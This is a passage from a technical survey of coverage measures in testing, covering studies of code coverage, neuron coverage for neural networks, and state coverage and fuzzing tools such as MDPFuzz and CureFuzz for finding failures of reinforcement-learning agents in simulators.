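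Much of that gain can come from running more tests. Suppose the crashes fill half of one cell in the lander's 100-cell grid, and the tester merges the cells into 25 blocks of four. One test per block has a 12.5% chance of finding a crash. Running four tests per block, 100 in total, increases the chance to 41%, and running one test in each of the original 100 cells increases it to 50%.

### Experiments on ordinary programs

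In most experiments on programs, researchers create faulty versions of a program, draw many test suites from a large pool of tests, and compare each suite's coverage with the share of faulty versions it detects.

Hutchins, Foster and colleagues (1994) tested 130 faulty versions of seven small C programs in *Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria*. For each test suite, they measured coverage of branches and of the links between where a program sets a variable and where it uses it. Suites with more than 90% coverage usually found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size, and effectiveness often improved markedly as coverage rose from 90% to 100%. But even 100% coverage did not reliably indicate an effective suite.

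These programs had at most 512 lines of executable code. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java programs with between 80,000 and 724,000 lines in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They drew 31,000 suites at random from the developers' own tests, with 1,000 of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on). A tool then created thousands of *mutants*, copies of a program with one small change, such as a reversed condition. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test in the suite fails on it.

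They scored each suite by the share of all mutants it killed, and by the share it killed among the mutants whose changed line it had run. The table gives the Kendall correlation between each score and statement coverage, with suites of all sizes pooled. This correlation compares every pair of suites. It is 1 if the suite with higher coverage always had the higher score, −1 if it always had the lower score, and 0 if there was no tendency either way.

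| Program | Tests in the full suite | Correlation with share of all mutants killed | Correlation with share of reached mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 1,415 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 7,947 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 628 | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 1,764 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 3,857 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, every correlation between coverage and fault detection fell, and for Joda Time it dropped to about zero. For Apache POI, the correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants killed fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size, so coverage was still somewhat informative there. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better, because suites that scored high on one kind also scored high on the others.

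The negative figure for HSQLDB comes from tests that run a lot of code but detect few of its faults. Counting every cell an RL episode visits inflates coverage in the same way.

The results don't directly contradict those of Hutchins and colleagues, because few of the Java suites reached very high coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that a benefit that appears only above 90% is of little use to most developers, though it could matter to a safety team that insists on 100%. A weakness of their scoring is that they assumed any mutant the full suite missed was not really faulty. This removed up to 35% of the mutants, possibly including some of the hardest to detect. Apache POI's full suite therefore had a perfect score, although it ran only 67% of the program's statements.

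### Whether to hold the number of tests fixed

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath et al., 2014), presented at the same conference, reported nearly the opposite result. The study compared the unmodified test suites of about 200 Java projects. Statement coverage was a good predictor of the share of mutants a suite killed, and adding the number of tests did not improve the prediction.

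Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that experimenters shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed. Developers write tests to exercise a new feature or expose a bug, not to reach an exact number, and one test may accomplish as much as ten others. Drawing tests at random from a pool doesn't resemble this process.

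They also object on statistical grounds that the number of tests and coverage rise together so closely that fixing one leaves little variation in the other. If the two were perfectly correlated, fixing the number of tests would fix coverage too, and the correlation between coverage and fault detection could not be calculated. A drop in that correlation when the number of tests is fixed doesn't show that coverage is irrelevant, since extra tests may find more faults because they reach more code.

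They also criticize experiments that score a suite only by whether it detects one particular fault. The Pearson correlation between such a yes-or-no result and a normally distributed measure can't exceed 0.8. If 90% of suites detect the fault, the limit falls to 0.58, so a "moderate" correlation may be the highest possible. This limit doesn't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who used Kendall correlations and scored each suite on thousands of mutants.

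The objection about developers' habits is weaker for RL. Simulator episodes are much more uniform than handwritten tests, computing time limits how many the tester can run, and random starts are a practical alternative to chosen ones. It therefore makes sense to ask whether coverage adds anything when the number of episodes is fixed.

The lander example shows that the statistical objection still applies. A campaign of 100 random starts usually covers between 57 and 69 of the 100 cells. If the crashes fill half of one cell, a campaign that covers 57 cells has about a 37% chance of finding a crash, and one that covers 69 cells has about a 41% chance. Running 200 random starts raises the chance to 63%. An experiment with a fixed number of starts would show a weak correlation between coverage and detection, even though the tester can't find a crash without reaching the bad cell. A better experiment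 would compare random starts with starts chosen for coverage, using the same number of each.

### Tests generated to satisfy a criterion

Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015) made this kind of comparison for programs in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*. The comparison has practical importance in aviation, where a standard requires tests for the most critical software to satisfy a strict criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. Tools can now generate such tests automatically.

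One study compared test suites generated to satisfy one of four coverage criteria with random suites of the same size on seven example systems. The results varied between systems, but the random suites often found at least as many faults. Coverage was more useful for selecting tests from a randomly generated set than for generating them. Subsets selected to satisfy a criterion found up to 13.5% more faults than suites generated to satisfy it.

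A tool that generates tests only for coverage can stop as soon as a test reaches the required code, whether or not a fault there would change the program's output. Gay and colleagues got better results with a stricter criterion that also requires each condition's effect to reach an output that the tester checks. Suites generated to meet that criterion could find more faults than random suites of the same size. RL episodes that end soon after entering a new cell can miss faults in the same way.

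### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input often ran 100% of a system's code while activating less than 10% of the network's *neurons*, the small units that each compute one number. They proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of tests, and $f(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, then

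$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N : f(n,x)>t \text{ for some } x\in T\}|}{|N|},$$

where $t$ is a threshold chosen by the tester.

The tool DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and gradually changes an input so that one network gives a different output from the others and inactive neurons become active. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. For example, when it slightly darkened a road image, a driving network that had correctly turned left turned right, into a guardrail. The generated inputs also had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones. But the tool searches for differing outputs as well as coverage, so its success at finding errors doesn't show that coverage helped.

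Pei and colleagues illustrate the need for coverage with a network that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active, as they might be for a clown. Neuron coverage doesn't require testing that combination. An ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron and a red car activates the "red" neuron, so these two images cover both neurons without revealing the error.

Later measures divide the neurons' behaviour more finely. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, define several of them:

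| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Sections reached when each neuron's output range in training is cut into $k$ equal parts |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Cases in which a neuron's output goes above or below its range in training |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons whose output goes above that range |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test |

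Coverage percentages depend heavily on the settings. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, ran the same test images through a 54-layer network. Neuron coverage was 99.95% with a threshold of 0.3 and 20% with a threshold of 0.9. Dividing each neuron's range into 10 sections gave 99% coverage, and dividing it into 10,000 gave 58%. A few inputs can also be enough for high coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron.

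### Doubts about neuron coverage, and evidence for its successors

According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Zenan Li and colleagues found in 2019 that tests with high coverage exposed errors mainly because they were designed to fool the network. On natural inputs, they found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the error rate.

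In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with a standard method for creating *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer. When they modified the method to also increase neuron coverage, it became worse at producing such examples. Kim and colleagues add that the resulting inputs could look less natural.

Yan and colleagues reported in the same year that a coverage-driven tool found fewer errors than the standard adversarial method, and that retraining on its tests did not reliably make networks more robust. Yang and colleagues repeated this work with four datasets and nine networks and reached the same conclusions. They also retrained networks on generated inputs that had increased coverage and on generated inputs that had not, and found no significant difference in the results. This comparison tests fairly directly whether the increase in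 coverage mattered. However, retraining on adversarial examples did not repair the errors that the coverage-driven tool had found, which is a point in the tool's favour.

Some newer measures have done better. *Surprise coverage* compares a network's internal response to a test with its responses to the training data, divides the range of differences into buckets, and counts how many buckets the tests fill. The survey describes a 2024 comparison by a different Yan and colleagues, which used test suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, while measures based on neuron outputs did not. Also in 2024, Wang and colleagues used a version of surprise coverage to decide which ordinary inputs to check first. Their method found errors sooner than methods based on the network's own uncertainty.

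This is the strongest evidence in favour of coverage for neural networks, because the number of tests can't explain it. However, two earlier comparisons in the survey found that uncertainty was a better guide than coverage. The results are also about finding errors rather than gaining confidence in a network that passes its tests.

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, which scores how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. It outperformed older measures in their experiments, but Kim and colleagues point out that adding tests can lower the score, which breaks the monotonicity rule. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the tester now has more information. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends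 on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

By May 2025, the survey had counted 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing for neural networks. It concludes that the usefulness of internal coverage as an indicator of adequate testing is under "serious scrutiny", and that higher coverage does not necessarily improve error detection. It still calls coverage-guided testing a cornerstone of quality assurance, and recommends new measures tied to the purpose of the test, such as coverage of input regions where a network has low confidence.

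### Neuron coverage in an RL agent

Most of this research uses image classifiers. In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) applied neuron coverage to Mountain Car, a standard RL exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The agent observes its position and speed, loses one point per step, and earns ten for reaching the top. Each episode lasts at most 200 steps.

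They trained two networks with different designs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative coverage in training | 95% | 86% |
| Test episodes | 37,260 | 74,240 |
| Test episodes in which the car reached the top | 42% | 77% |
| Correlation between coverage and reward | −0.06 | −0.56 |

The network with higher coverage in training succeeded less often, and within each model higher coverage was not associated with higher reward. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that good neuron coverage doesn't necessarily mean success at the task.

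Two networks on one simple task can't establish much more than that. Episode length may also explain part of the negative correlation. Low-reward episodes are long in this task, and if coverage accumulates over the episode, a longer run gives more neurons a chance to activate.

The study also measured how coverage correlates with reward, whereas most of the program experiments measured whether suites with higher coverage detect more faults. A good measure for finding failures might well rise in episodes where the agent does badly. A negative correlation with reward is therefore evidence against treating coverage as a sign of a good agent, but it could be useful to someone looking for failures. According to the survey, Shi and colleagues found a similar negative correlation and used coverage to select sequences of states for testing.

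### Coverage, number of tests and diversity

Adding tests to a suite never lowers a monotone coverage measure or the number of faults found, and it usually makes the suite more varied. Coverage and the number of faults found are therefore almost guaranteed to correlate positively across suites of different sizes, even if coverage contributes nothing to fault detection.

Many experiments on neural networks have this problem. The survey lists nine studies that checked whether coverage rose as they added error-revealing inputs to a suite, and five that kept the suite's size fixed while increasing the share of such inputs. One of the nine introduced input distribution coverage, which divides a learned set of input features into ranges and counts the combinations that the tests reach. This measure is closer to a partition of an agent's situations than neuron coverage is. Kim and colleagues report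 that it correlates strongly with fault detection, but the growth of the suites alone could produce such a correlation.

Kim and colleagues suggest comparing measures on a sequence of test suites, each containing all the tests in the one before. This avoids guessing which of two unrelated suites is better, and can show how sensitive a measure is to added tests. But it makes size and coverage rise together by design, so it can't show whether coverage provides any information beyond the number of tests.

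Holding test suite size fixed doesn't fully isolate the effect of coverage, because a suite with higher coverage may also be more diverse or contain more unusual inputs. Diversity also depends on how the researcher measures it, since two images that look almost identical to a person can produce very different responses inside a network.

Conversely, a small suite can match a large one on coverage, which is just as important for safety. Kim and colleagues grouped a standard set of 10,000 test images into 40 clusters and picked one image from each. By that measure, the 40 images covered as much as all 10,000. If a network classified 40 randomly drawn images correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 7.2%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 images.

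## Experiments on state coverage when testing RL agents

Most coverage measures designed for RL count the situations the agent has been in and don't examine its network. Since 2022, researchers have mainly tested whether steering tests towards new situations exposes more failures. This matters even when a tester finds no failures, because passed tests are more reassuring if they were likely to expose one.

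### Grids, training ranges and combinations of variables

Suppose a state has $d$ variables, and the tester cuts the range of each into $b$ equal bins. The grid coverage of a set of tests is

$$C_{\text{grid}}=\frac{\text{number of cells visited}}{b^d}.$$

The score depends heavily on $b$. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* reports the coverage that three testing tools achieved on an RL agent in the driving simulator CARLA, measured with three different grids:

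| Tool | 5 bins per variable | 10 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 7.3% | 1.3% | 0.0030% |
| G-Model | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0024% |
| CureFuzz | 8.0% | 3.4% | 0.010% |

CureFuzz's score falls by a factor of 800 when the number of bins increases from 5 to 100. MDPFuzz scores higher than G-Model with 5 bins, lower with 10 and higher again with 100, although the margins of error overlap with 10 and 100 bins.

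The choice of variables matters at least as much. Mazouni and Gotlieb count 406 variables in the inputs of a CARLA test. A grid with five bins for each variable would have about $10^{284}$ cells, so a coverage score of 8% is possible only if the grid leaves out nearly all of the variables.

Other measures take the range of each variable from the states that the agent visited in training. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes several that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Boundary coverage* measures whether the tests reach the ends of the training ranges. With two ends per variable, one way to write it is

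$$C_{\text{boundary}}=\frac{\text{number of range ends reached}}{2d}.$$

*Multisection coverage* cuts the training ranges into $k$ equal sections and gives the share that the tests visit. A related measure looks at single variables, pairs or larger combinations. For combinations of $t$ variables, it can take the form

$$C_t=\frac{\sum_{V}\text{number of cells visited in the grid over }V}{\binom{d}{t}k^t},$$

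where $V$ runs over every set of $t$ variables. With $t=d$, this is the full grid again.

A run can score high on single variables while covering almost none of the full grid. Suppose there are ten variables with ten sections each, and a run passes through ten states. Every variable is in its first section in the first state, its second section in the second state, and so on. Coverage is 100% for single variables, 10% for pairs and one billionth for the full grid.

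*State-action coverage* counts pairs of a state cell and an action. With $K$ cells and $|A|$ possible actions,

$$C_{\text{state-action}}=\frac{\text{number of cell-action pairs observed}}{K\,|A|}.$$

An agent that always takes the same action within a cell can never score above $1/|A|$, or 25% with four actions, however thorough the tests. An erratic agent can score much higher. This measure therefore depends on the agent's behaviour as well as the tests.

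### A percentage without a denominator

For agents built on language models, *AgentAssay* counts the number $n$ of different abstract states that the tests reach and calculates

$$C_{\text{state}}=1-e^{-n/\lambda}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the number of abstract states that the tester expects for that kind of agent.

The result lies between 0 and 1 but is not a proportion. If an agent has exactly 100 abstract states and the tests reach all of them, the score is 63% if the tester set $\lambda$ to 100, 86% with $\lambda=50$, and 39% with $\lambda=200$. To score 95%, the tests would have to reach three times as many states as the tester expected to exist. *AgentAssay* concedes that exploration has "no fixed ceiling" and that setting $\lambda$ from early test runs creates a "chicken-and-egg problem".

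The same framework measures coverage of an agent's paths more carefully, by estimating how many paths exist. If the tests find $D$ different paths, of which $f_1$ occur once and $f_2$ occur twice, the estimated total is $D+f_1^2/(2f_2)$. With 40 paths, 20 of them seen once and 10 seen twice, the estimate is 60 and coverage is 40/60, or 67%. If the next test finds a new path, the estimate rises to 63 and coverage falls to 65%. The fall is reasonable because a new path suggests that more remain, but it makes the score a poor target for testers.

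*AgentAssay* also claims that higher coverage goes with better fault detection, and cites its own experiments as support. Those experiments report token use, costs and response times, not faults. In a later experiment the agents passed every trial, so there were no failures for coverage to predict.

### How MDPFuzz uses coverage

*Fuzzing* means testing a program automatically with large numbers of generated inputs, many of them small random changes to earlier ones. Qi Pang and colleagues introduced MDPFuzz, a fuzzing tool for agents, in 2022. It works as follows:

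1. Draw starting states at random and run the agent from each one.
2. Run the agent again from a slightly altered copy of each start. The absolute difference in total reward is the start's *sensitivity*.
3. Store the starts in a pool, along with their rewards, their sensitivities and a measure of how familiar the visited states are.
4. Pick a start from the pool with probability proportional to its sensitivity, change it slightly, and run the agent.
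5. If the agent fails, record the changed start as a failure.
6. If the agent does not fail, add the changed start to the pool if it earned less reward than the original or led through unfamiliar states.
7. Repeat from step 4 until the time runs out.

In MDPFuzz, coverage affects the search only through the second condition in step 6. Removing that condition turns off coverage guidance and changes nothing else, which makes MDPFuzz a good subject for an experiment on coverage guidance.

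To measure familiarity, MDPFuzz fits two *Gaussian mixture models*, which are probability distributions made by adding up bell-shaped curves. One describes single states and the other describes pairs of successive states. For a run through the states $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the density is

$$p(x_1)\cdot\frac{p(x_1,x_2)}{p(x_1)}\cdot\frac{p(x_2,x_3)}{p(x_2)}\cdots\frac{p(x_{m-1},x_m)}{p(x_{m-1})}.$$

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current state. A low result means the run is unlike earlier runs, so MDPFuzz treats it as new.

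Densities can exceed 1, so the product can become extremely large or small in long runs. If every fraction is 0.9, the product over 300 steps is about $2\times10^{-14}$. If every fraction is 1.1, it is about $3\times10^{12}$. The product also depends on the units. If position is the state's only variable, recording it in centimetres instead of metres divides every fraction by 100. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most values were close to either zero or infinity, and that raising the threshold for "unfamiliar" from 0.01 to 1 made little difference.

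### The replication of MDPFuzz

Pang and colleagues reported that coverage guidance helped MDPFuzz find more failures. When Mazouni and Gotlieb examined the original code, they found serious bugs. In a task where several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the code stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The stored states therefore changed during each run, and the pool of starting states filled up with final states. Tests that began from them were very short. In a walking task, one attempted change in five left the starting state unchanged. The code included a version without coverage guidance for only one of the four tasks, and that version still spent time calculating coverage.

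They repaired the code and ran both versions for the same length of time. The version without coverage found more failures in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, CARLA, the version with coverage found more, even though it ran fewer tests.

They then rewrote both versions from scratch, following the published algorithm, and added three tasks. They ran 5,000 tests per task with each version, repeated this five times (three for CARLA), and fixed the randomness in the tasks. The version without coverage found at least as many failures as the version with it in all seven tasks. It found 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in ACAS Xu, although its ACAS Xu results varied widely between repetitions. Computing time can't explain these differences, because both versions ran the same number of tests.

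Mazouni and Gotlieb also tried 20 other settings of the mixture models and found none that justified using the models. Both versions found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks. All three methods tied on the seventh, Lunar Lander, even though its failures are concentrated in parts of the input space.

These experiments count against one density measure, and other measures of newness might do better. They also show that something other than coverage guided the search successfully. Without coverage, MDPFuzz keeps starting states that lower the reward and favours those where small changes have large effects.

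*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* describes a testing method by Tappler and colleagues that uses depth-first search to find a route that solves the task. The search backtracks when it gets stuck, which reveals the boundary states where the tests begin. The method chooses tests because they are close to danger, whether or not they are new.

### Six methods with twelve hours each

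In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared random testing with five fuzzing methods on MountainCar, the walking task BipedalWalker and driving in CARLA. The agents were fairly reliable, with failure rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% on 1,000 random starts. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. They counted a crash only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded from the same start. The researchers left out the search by Tappler and colleagues because they could not readily reproduce it.

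Besides an updated version of MDPFuzz, they tested these methods:

- SeqDivFuzz uses state coverage as its main guide, and stops a run early if its states resemble those of earlier runs.
- CureFuzz favours starts that lead to states its neural network predicts poorly.
- QDFuzz looks for failures that differ from each other in behaviour.
- G-Model learns what normal tests look like and generates unusual ones.

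The table shows the average number of crashes, with the share of tests that ended in a crash in brackets.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.9%) |
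| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.8%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every task, and random testing came second in the two simpler ones. SeqDivFuzz, the method guided most directly by state coverage, came last in the two harder tasks. The CARLA figures are rough, since the standard deviation was more than half the average for MDPFuzz, QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz.

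A method can also raise its crash count by finding nearly the same failure repeatedly. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if either the start or the trajectory differs, so tiny changes to one failing start can add to the total.

### Whether MDPFuzz's success was due to coverage

The success of MDPFuzz would contradict the replication only if Kang and colleagues ran it with coverage guidance, as Pang and colleagues designed it. They say they chose the "updated version" because the replication had found that simpler methods often beat coverage guidance, but they don't say outright that coverage was switched off. The replication's software, PyPI's *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, can run with or without the mixture models, so the version's name doesn't settle the question either.

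Coverage guidance was probably off in the version of MDPFuzz that Kang and colleagues used. They describe that version as lightweight and guided by sensitivity, and credit much of its success to speed. Its speed is also the best evidence that coverage was off, since it ran 81% as many BipedalWalker tests as random testing did in the same time. In the replication, calculating coverage more than doubled this task's total running time, so a version with coverage should have run fewer than half as many tests. If coverage was off, the two studies agree, and the comparison does not support MDPFuzz's coverage guidance.

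### Equal time and equal numbers of tests

A method that calculates coverage has less time left for running tests. The comparison therefore depends on whether the researcher gives every method the same time or the same number of tests. For SeqDivFuzz, the crash rates that Kang and colleagues report allow both comparisons:

| Task | Tests SeqDivFuzz ran | Crashes it found | Random testing, same number of tests | Random testing, same 12 hours |
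|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 86,868 | 1,048 | about 794 | 5,731 |
| BipedalWalker | 7,413 | 97 | about 134 | 8,026 |
| CARLA | 2,067 | 77 | about 137 | 157 |

On MountainCar, SeqDivFuzz found about a third more crashes per test than random testing, but random testing ran seven times as many tests and so found more crashes in total. On the two harder tasks, BipedalWalker and CARLA, SeqDivFuzz found fewer crashes both per test and in total. Having time for fewer tests explains most of its shortfall on BipedalWalker but very little of it on CARLA.

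Some methods also didn't use the full 12 hours allowed. SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz discard so many starts that they ran out within about four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker experiment, which is also the number of starts it was given. This suggests that a limit in its design stopped the search while there were still failures to find.

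With an equal number of tests, MDPFuzz's advantage over random testing grew from 2% to 44% on MountainCar and from 49% to 84% on BipedalWalker. QDFuzz had the highest crash rate per test on BipedalWalker, but it ran about a third as many tests as MDPFuzz and so found fewer crashes.

If a random test takes $e$ seconds and guidance adds $a$ seconds, the guided method finds more failures in the same time only if its failure rate per test is more than $(e+a)/e$ times the random rate. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* reports that the original MDPFuzz spent 0.97 seconds on analysis per test for BipedalWalker and 0.86 seconds for CARLA. In the 2026 comparison, a random test took about 0.1 seconds on BipedalWalker and 18 seconds on CARLA. Guidance would therefore have to raise the failure rate per test to about 11 times the random rate on BipedalWalker, but only about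 5% above it on CARLA. These figures are approximate because the two studies used different computers.

Coverage guidance should therefore be most likely to help in slow, realistic simulators. The results from CARLA are mixed. Coverage helped the repaired version of the original MDPFuzz but hurt the rewritten version. SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz found fewer crashes than random testing, though their results varied a lot.

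In Kang and colleagues' experiments, random testing produced crash rates of 0.9%, 1.8% and 6.6%, close to the failure rates they had already measured on 1,000 random starts. The 15.2% that MDPFuzz reached on CARLA mostly reflects how well it searches. For the same reason, the zero-failure bound would not apply to a guided campaign in which every test passed.

### Evidence in favour of exploring new states

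The best results for exploration come from CureFuzz. It uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output for every state the agent visits. The prediction is poor for unfamiliar states, so the average error over a run measures how new the run is. CureFuzz then gives each start the score

$$e^{-\alpha r}+e^{\beta i}+\gamma q,$$

where $r$ is the total reward, $i$ is the newness and $q$ is how far the final state moves when the start changes slightly. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each part. Starts with higher scores have a higher chance of selection.

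*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* compares CureFuzz with the original MDPFuzz and with a version of CureFuzz that lacks the newness measure. Each tool ran for 12 hours, and the figures are averages of five experiments.

| Agent | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without newness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, trained by RL | 120 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, trained by imitation | 86 | 181 | 53 |
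| ACAS Xu | 183 | 268 | 46 |
| Cooperative navigation | 52 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz also achieved the highest or joint highest state coverage for every agent, and its crashes fell into more grid cells than MDPFuzz's. The size of this gap in crash cells depends on how finely the grid divides each variable. For the first agent in the table, with 5 bins per variable, CureFuzz's crashes occupied 10 cells and MDPFuzz's occupied 9. With 100 bins, they occupied 89 and 30.

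The last column is the most important evidence, because CureFuzz found 44% to 84% fewer crashes without the newness measure. This is hard to reconcile with the replication, where removing coverage from MDPFuzz did no harm. Prediction error may be a better guide than mixture density. But the CureFuzz study did not include random testing, and according to GitHub's *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ*, CureFuzz's code builds on the MDPFuzz code in which the replication found bugs. When Kang and colleagues compared CureFuzz with random testing, random testing found more crashes in all three tasks.

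In the same study, higher coverage did not consistently go with more crashes. Between MDPFuzz and G-Model, the tool with higher coverage found fewer crashes for three of the five agents and more for one. For the fifth, which tool had higher coverage depends on the number of bins. In cooperative navigation, G-Model had the lowest coverage of the three tools but found the most crashes, 185 compared with CureFuzz's 85, because it concentrated on positions near the edge of the allowed area.

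A tester might accept fewer crashes if they were more varied. Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes into clusters of similar behaviour. On CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into only 2 clusters on average, while SeqDivFuzz's 77 fell into 8.4, G-Model's 188 into 10.4, and random testing's into 6.2. On BipedalWalker the order was nearly reversed. SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz had 2 clusters each, compared with 13 for MDPFuzz and about 16 each for random testing and QDFuzz. In statistical tests across all three tasks, random testing ranked in the top group for variety of behaviour, and SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz ranked below it. So exploration can produce more varied failures, but not reliably.

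The methods also seem to find different failures. Kang and colleagues report almost no overlap between the starts from which different methods produced crashes, and recommend combining methods. If they compared the original starts that all methods shared, the low overlap is strong evidence that each method misses many failures. If they compared the altered starts, almost any two searches would show little overlap, because the values are continuous. The crashes themselves had much in common, since a classifier trained on the last 25 steps before one method's crashes identified the crashes of every other method with at least 93% accuracy.

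Varied failures may be more useful for repairs. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent separately on the crashes from each method. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes left all six methods finding fewer crashes, by between 2% and 80%. SeqDivFuzz had supplied only 85 crashes, while MDPFuzz had supplied nearly 9,000. Yet the agent retrained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes still failed on 1.6% of the 1,000 random starts, the same share as before, and about 14 of its 16 failures were on starts that the original agent had passed. Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes reduced the number that QDFuzz could find by 42%, but the failure rate on random starts went from 1.6% to 1.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. A fall in the number of crashes that a guided search can find is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become safer overall.

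## Where in the state space RL agents fail

A partition is most useful when an agent's failures fill a few cells and the tester can guess which ones. For some simple tasks, researchers have run enough tests to map the failures.

### A map of Lunar Lander

Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped where an agent fails on Lunar Lander while investigating why fuzzing did no better there than random testing. They fixed the terrain, so the starts differed only in the initial horizontal and vertical forces on the spacecraft. They ran the agent from four million evenly spaced starts, using 2,000 values of each force. About 0.5% of the runs failed. The failures were spread unevenly over the map, with a dense region in the lower right corner.

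Clustering like this can help a tester a great deal. If half of all failures lay in one cell of a 10 by 10 grid, a random start in that cell would fail 25% of the time, compared with 0.5% over the whole map. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, plotted the rewards of another Lunar Lander agent and found a possible reason why the fuzzers did not benefit from clustering. This agent's failures were also in the lower right, but many safe landings from the middle of the map earned low rewards. A search that follows low rewards could therefore spend its time in the middle instead of the lower right.

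### Testing the hard parts of a task first

Lin and colleagues choose tests by how hard the task is instead of by reward. In Cart Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The hardest starts should be those where the cart is far from the centre, the pole is tilted, and both are moving. In Lunar Lander, the hardest starts should be those with the strongest initial forces. In Mountain Car, they should be those where the car is at rest near the bottom of the valley. A tester can work out which starts are hardest without knowing anything about the agent.

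Their method, *Prior Random Testing* (PRT), builds each new test one variable at a time:

1. For each variable, find the widest gap between the values tried so far.
2. Take the variable with the widest gap and choose a new value in that gap.
3. Keep only the earlier tests that have similar values of that variable, and repeat for the remaining variables.

PRT counts a gap at the edge of a range in full and a gap between two earlier values as half, so it tries extreme values early. For Mountain Car, where the hardest starts should be in the middle, the tester swaps the middle and the edges of each range. PRT doesn't use the results of earlier runs.

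Lin and colleagues compared PRT with random testing on four agents and repeated each experiment 20 times. The fourth agent controls a simulated humanoid that has to walk without falling. The table shows the average number of tests needed to find the first failure. The last column gives the lowest average that any method could achieve just by spreading its tests evenly.

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random starts | Random testing | PRT | Limit for even spreading |
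|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 492 | 63 | 221 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 70 | 305 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 893 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 446 |

The limit follows from a short argument. If each test is equally likely to land anywhere, the first $n$ tests find a failure with probability at most $n\theta$, where $\theta$ is the failure rate. The average number of tests up to the first failure is therefore at least

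$$\sum_{n\ge 0}\max(0,\,1-n\theta)\approx\frac{1}{2\theta}.$$

PRT beat this limit in the first three tasks, so spreading tests evenly can't fully explain its success there. Concentrating on the hard parts of the task must also have helped, which supports Hamlet and Taylor's advice to build cells around suspected weaknesses. On Humanoid, spreading tests evenly could explain the whole gain.

### Blocks and points

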